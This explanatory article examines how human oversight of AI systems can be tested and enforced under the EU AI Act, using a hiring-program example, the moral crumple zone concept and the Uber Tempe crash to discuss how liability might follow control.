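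| Situation | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct results changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program, attentive recruiters | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor program, passive recruiters | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Accurate program, recruiters who change files at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |

The override rate equals *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the program's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. The override rate alone can't be used to work out all three. A high rate is also ambiguous, because the program may be poor or the recruiters may distrust a good one. A sudden change is more informative. If the rate falls from 5% to 1% in a month when the provider has changed nothing, the chain should find out whether the recruiters have stopped reading.

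### Inserting known errors

Suppose the chain adds 600 test applications to the recruiters' queue. The program's result is correct for 540 of them, and the tester has replaced it with a wrong one for the other 60. The recruiters correct 48 of the 60 errors, a detection rate of 80%.

Another set of 60 errors would probably have given a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

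(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *s* is the share of errors caught (0.8), *n* is the number of inserted errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval runs from about 68% to 88%. If the provider assumed a detection rate of 90%, the test is evidence against that assumption, because the whole interval is below 90%. If a regulator required 75%, the test would be inconclusive, because 75% falls inside the interval. The regulator should therefore ask for the bottom of the interval to reach the required level. Otherwise, a company could pass by testing only a few errors and getting lucky. With 240 inserted errors and the same 80% caught, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%.

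The formula assumes that each catch is independent. If ten recruiters received six errors each, and some are much more careful than others, the real uncertainty is larger. An average of 48 out of 60 can also hide a serious weakness, for example if the recruiters caught all 40 obvious errors but only 8 of 20 misread Polish certificates.

Suppose the recruiters also wrongly change 27 of the 540 correct files, a false override rate of 5%. They still reduce the number of errors in the test from 60 to 39. But the tester made 10% of the results wrong, and the real program may be wrong in only 2% of cases. Out of 1,000 real files, the recruiters would then miss 4 of the 20 errors and add 49 new ones. The tester should therefore report both the miss rate and the false override rate, and apply them to the program's real error rate.

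### Realism, safety and awareness

Invented errors are often too easy to spot. The chain can make them more realistic by copying mistakes that applicants and auditors have found, but it can't copy kinds of mistakes that nobody has discovered.

The frequency of errors is harder to get right, because errors are usually rarer at work than in tests. If the program is normally wrong once in 200 files, a test at that rate would need 12,000 files to include 60 errors, which would take 1,200 hours at six minutes per file. The chain could instead insert the 60 errors into ordinary work over six months. If the recruiters read 2,000 files a month, inserting ten errors a month would raise the share of wrong results only from 0.5% to about 1%.

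Planting errors in live work to test oversight must not cause the harm that oversight is meant to prevent. A missed error in a job application does no damage if the applicant is fictional and the system removes the file before it takes up an interview slot. But a doctor who misses a wrong insulin dose could approve it for a real patient. A hospital should use simulated patients or past cases, or install a lock that blocks the planted dose whatever the doctor decides.

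Recruiters will read more carefully if they know it is a test day, so an announced test measures their best performance. A secret test comes closer to their ordinary performance, but staff may reasonably resent it, and data protection law limits covert monitoring. The chain could tell recruiters that test files appear throughout the year without identifying them. Even then, the results can mislead if managers use them to punish individuals. A recruiter who fears missing a planted error has a reason to change every doubtful ranking, which raises both the detection rate and the false override rate.

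### Time, groups and logs

Review time can rule out a proper check but can't prove that one took place. A recruiter can't have read an application in four seconds, but she may also not have read one that was open on her screen for ten minutes.

The chain should also compare outcomes for different groups before and after review. Suppose the program wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 qualified men and 50 of 1,000 qualified women. If the recruiters reinstate 30 of the men and 15 of the women, they correct 45% of the errors but leave 20 men and 35 women wrongly rejected. The review has then created a gap between the sexes that wasn't there before.

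Finally, an auditor can pick 20 finished rejections and try to reconstruct each one from the logs. The records should show the program's original result, the information on the recruiter's screen, any change she made and when she made it. If the system stores only the final decision, nobody can tell whether she changed the program's result or accepted it. Because deployers only have to keep logs for six months, the evidence may be gone by the time an applicant complains in the eighth month.

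### Who checks a system before sale

The hiring program's provider carries out its own conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, and declares the result. No outside body has to examine the program. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, as recital 43 of the European Union's 2026 amendment confirms. Even a biometric provider can assess its own system if it fully applies harmonised standards, once these exist.

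Products such as insulin pumps are checked under the procedure in their own safety laws, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. Under the amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws already protect people equally well, and it may then limit the matching AI Act duties, including human oversight. The regulation also removes machinery from the Act's direct regime, so the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

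There may also be a shortage of assessors. Recital 18 of the amendment allows bodies that already assess products to assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The bodies will need a designation under the AI Act when that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin.

For self-assessed systems, the main evidence is the technical documentation, which must show compliance clearly enough for an authority to judge it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider can document that the program has an override button and how it tested the button, but not how the chain's recruiters perform, because it writes the documentation before selling the program to the chain. An outside assessor would also lack that evidence unless a standard required tests with real users. The provider's monitoring after sale could supply it,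 and the Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring by 2 September 2027.

### Complaints, inspections and fines

After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. This includes the recruiter who has 76 seconds per file, and she may know about that limit better than anyone. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but this does not guarantee a decision in each case.

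An equality body that suspects discrimination can request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Its inspectors can enter premises, copy records and question staff. If the chain bought a recruitment agent from such a provider, the AI Office would supervise the provider and a national authority would supervise the chain. A recruiter might miss an error because the screen was confusing, because they were rushed, or both, so neither authority could fully investigate it alone.

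Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, when providers or deployers breach their duties for high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The amendment extended this to small mid-caps, which Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes as companies with under 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined at most €3 million, rather than €15 million. Giving authorities false or misleading information carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

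The amendment also allowed fines for a company that withholds information from a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one. This gives the seller of a general office agent a reason to disclose known failures. But each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a benefits office might escape a penalty that a supermarket would pay.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets individuals seek an explanation of a decision themselves. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems. If a person considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

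A useful answer to a rejected applicant might be that the program ranked her 212th because it found no recognised school certificate, and that a recruiter approved the result. She could then reply that the program had misread the certificate. If she were told only that the chain "uses AI to support recruitment", she would have nothing to dispute. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

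It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on this right yet. Before the amendment, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the classification rules in Article 6 don't apply until December 2027, so a chain could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then.

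Because of the exemption for older systems, an applicant rejected by an older program that has not been changed may not gain the right even in 2027.

The table gives the position in December 2026, based on the amendment and on Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oversight by design, technical documentation, conformity assessment | Binding from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
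| Deployers' duties, including keeping logs | Same dates |
| Complaints and fines (Articles 85 and 99) | In force, but there is no high-risk oversight duty to breach yet |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Outside the postponed sections; practical effect uncertain |

### The moral crumple zone

The AI Act's fines fall on organisations, but the public often blames the person nearest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

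After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, for example, American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed sensors on that model and was replacing them, but nobody had yet replaced those on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though research shows that people handle sudden handovers badly. No certificate covers the pilot and autopilot together, so when a handover fails, the pilot seems to be the only part that could have gone wrong. A checklist for AI oversight could have the same effect. If an auditor has confirmed that the override works and that the recruiter attended her training, the chain can use the completed checklist as evidence that the mistake was hers.

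Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. By the time the public learned of them, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. The argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't establish how courts divide legal liability.

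### The Tempe crash

The Uber test-car crash in Tempe shows that many decisions can contribute to one operator's failure. The car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road on the night of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

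The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to act. The company also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

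The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They found no sign that fatigue, drugs or inexperience had affected her, and described prolonged distraction like hers as a typical effect of automation complacency.

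Uber had made that distraction more dangerous by removing the second operator from each car. Cameras recorded the operators, so the company could have found out who was looking at a phone, but it rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, Uber adopted safeguards that it could have adopted earlier and that the operator could not: it restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

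The board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board voted 3–0, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), but its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The website Visual Expert criticises the board for blaming the operator after accepting so much evidence against the company. The board's findings are not verdicts, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

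Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The operator only partly fits Elish's concept. She could have put the phone away, so the blame was not entirely misplaced. But she was the only person criminally charged, although others had decided that the car would not brake, that she would work alone and that nobody would routinely check on her.

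### How liability could follow control

A fairer approach would hold each party responsible for what it could have changed. For a wrongful rejection that a recruiter failed to stop, the division might look like this:

| What went wrong | Who controlled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The override button didn't stop the letter | Provider | Test of the button and the letter queue |
| The recruiter had 76 seconds per file | Deployer | Staffing records and timestamps |
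| The provider knew about misread certificates but didn't warn the chain | Provider | Complaints and internal reports |
| The chain received the warning but didn't pass it on | Deployer | Messages and training records |
| The recruiter saw the mistake, had time to correct it and chose not to | Recruiter, with her employer answering to the applicant | Logs and her own account |

The recruiter should be held personally accountable only if she met the first three conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Gaube and colleagues drew on these conditions for their documentation template, and a template completed beforehand would help show whether she met them. The chain should have to prove that she did, because it holds the staffing records and the logs. This requirement would burden small employers, but most could meet it by keeping records that the AI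 Act will require anyway.

The company that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it often both affect how well people can oversee it. A recruiter may miss an error because the supplier's screen is confusing and because her employer rushes her, and an applicant can't be expected to work out how much each contributed. The law could let him claim the full loss from either company and leave the two to divide the cost between them.

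Companies could also try to transfer liability by giving someone else nominal control. A provider might add an override button mainly so that it can say the recruiter made the final decision. Courts would therefore have to ask what the recruiter could have done in the time available. In the Tempe crash, the operator hardly had control in the 1.2 seconds that Uber's design left for an emergency response, but she did have it during the 19 minutes when she could have watched the road.
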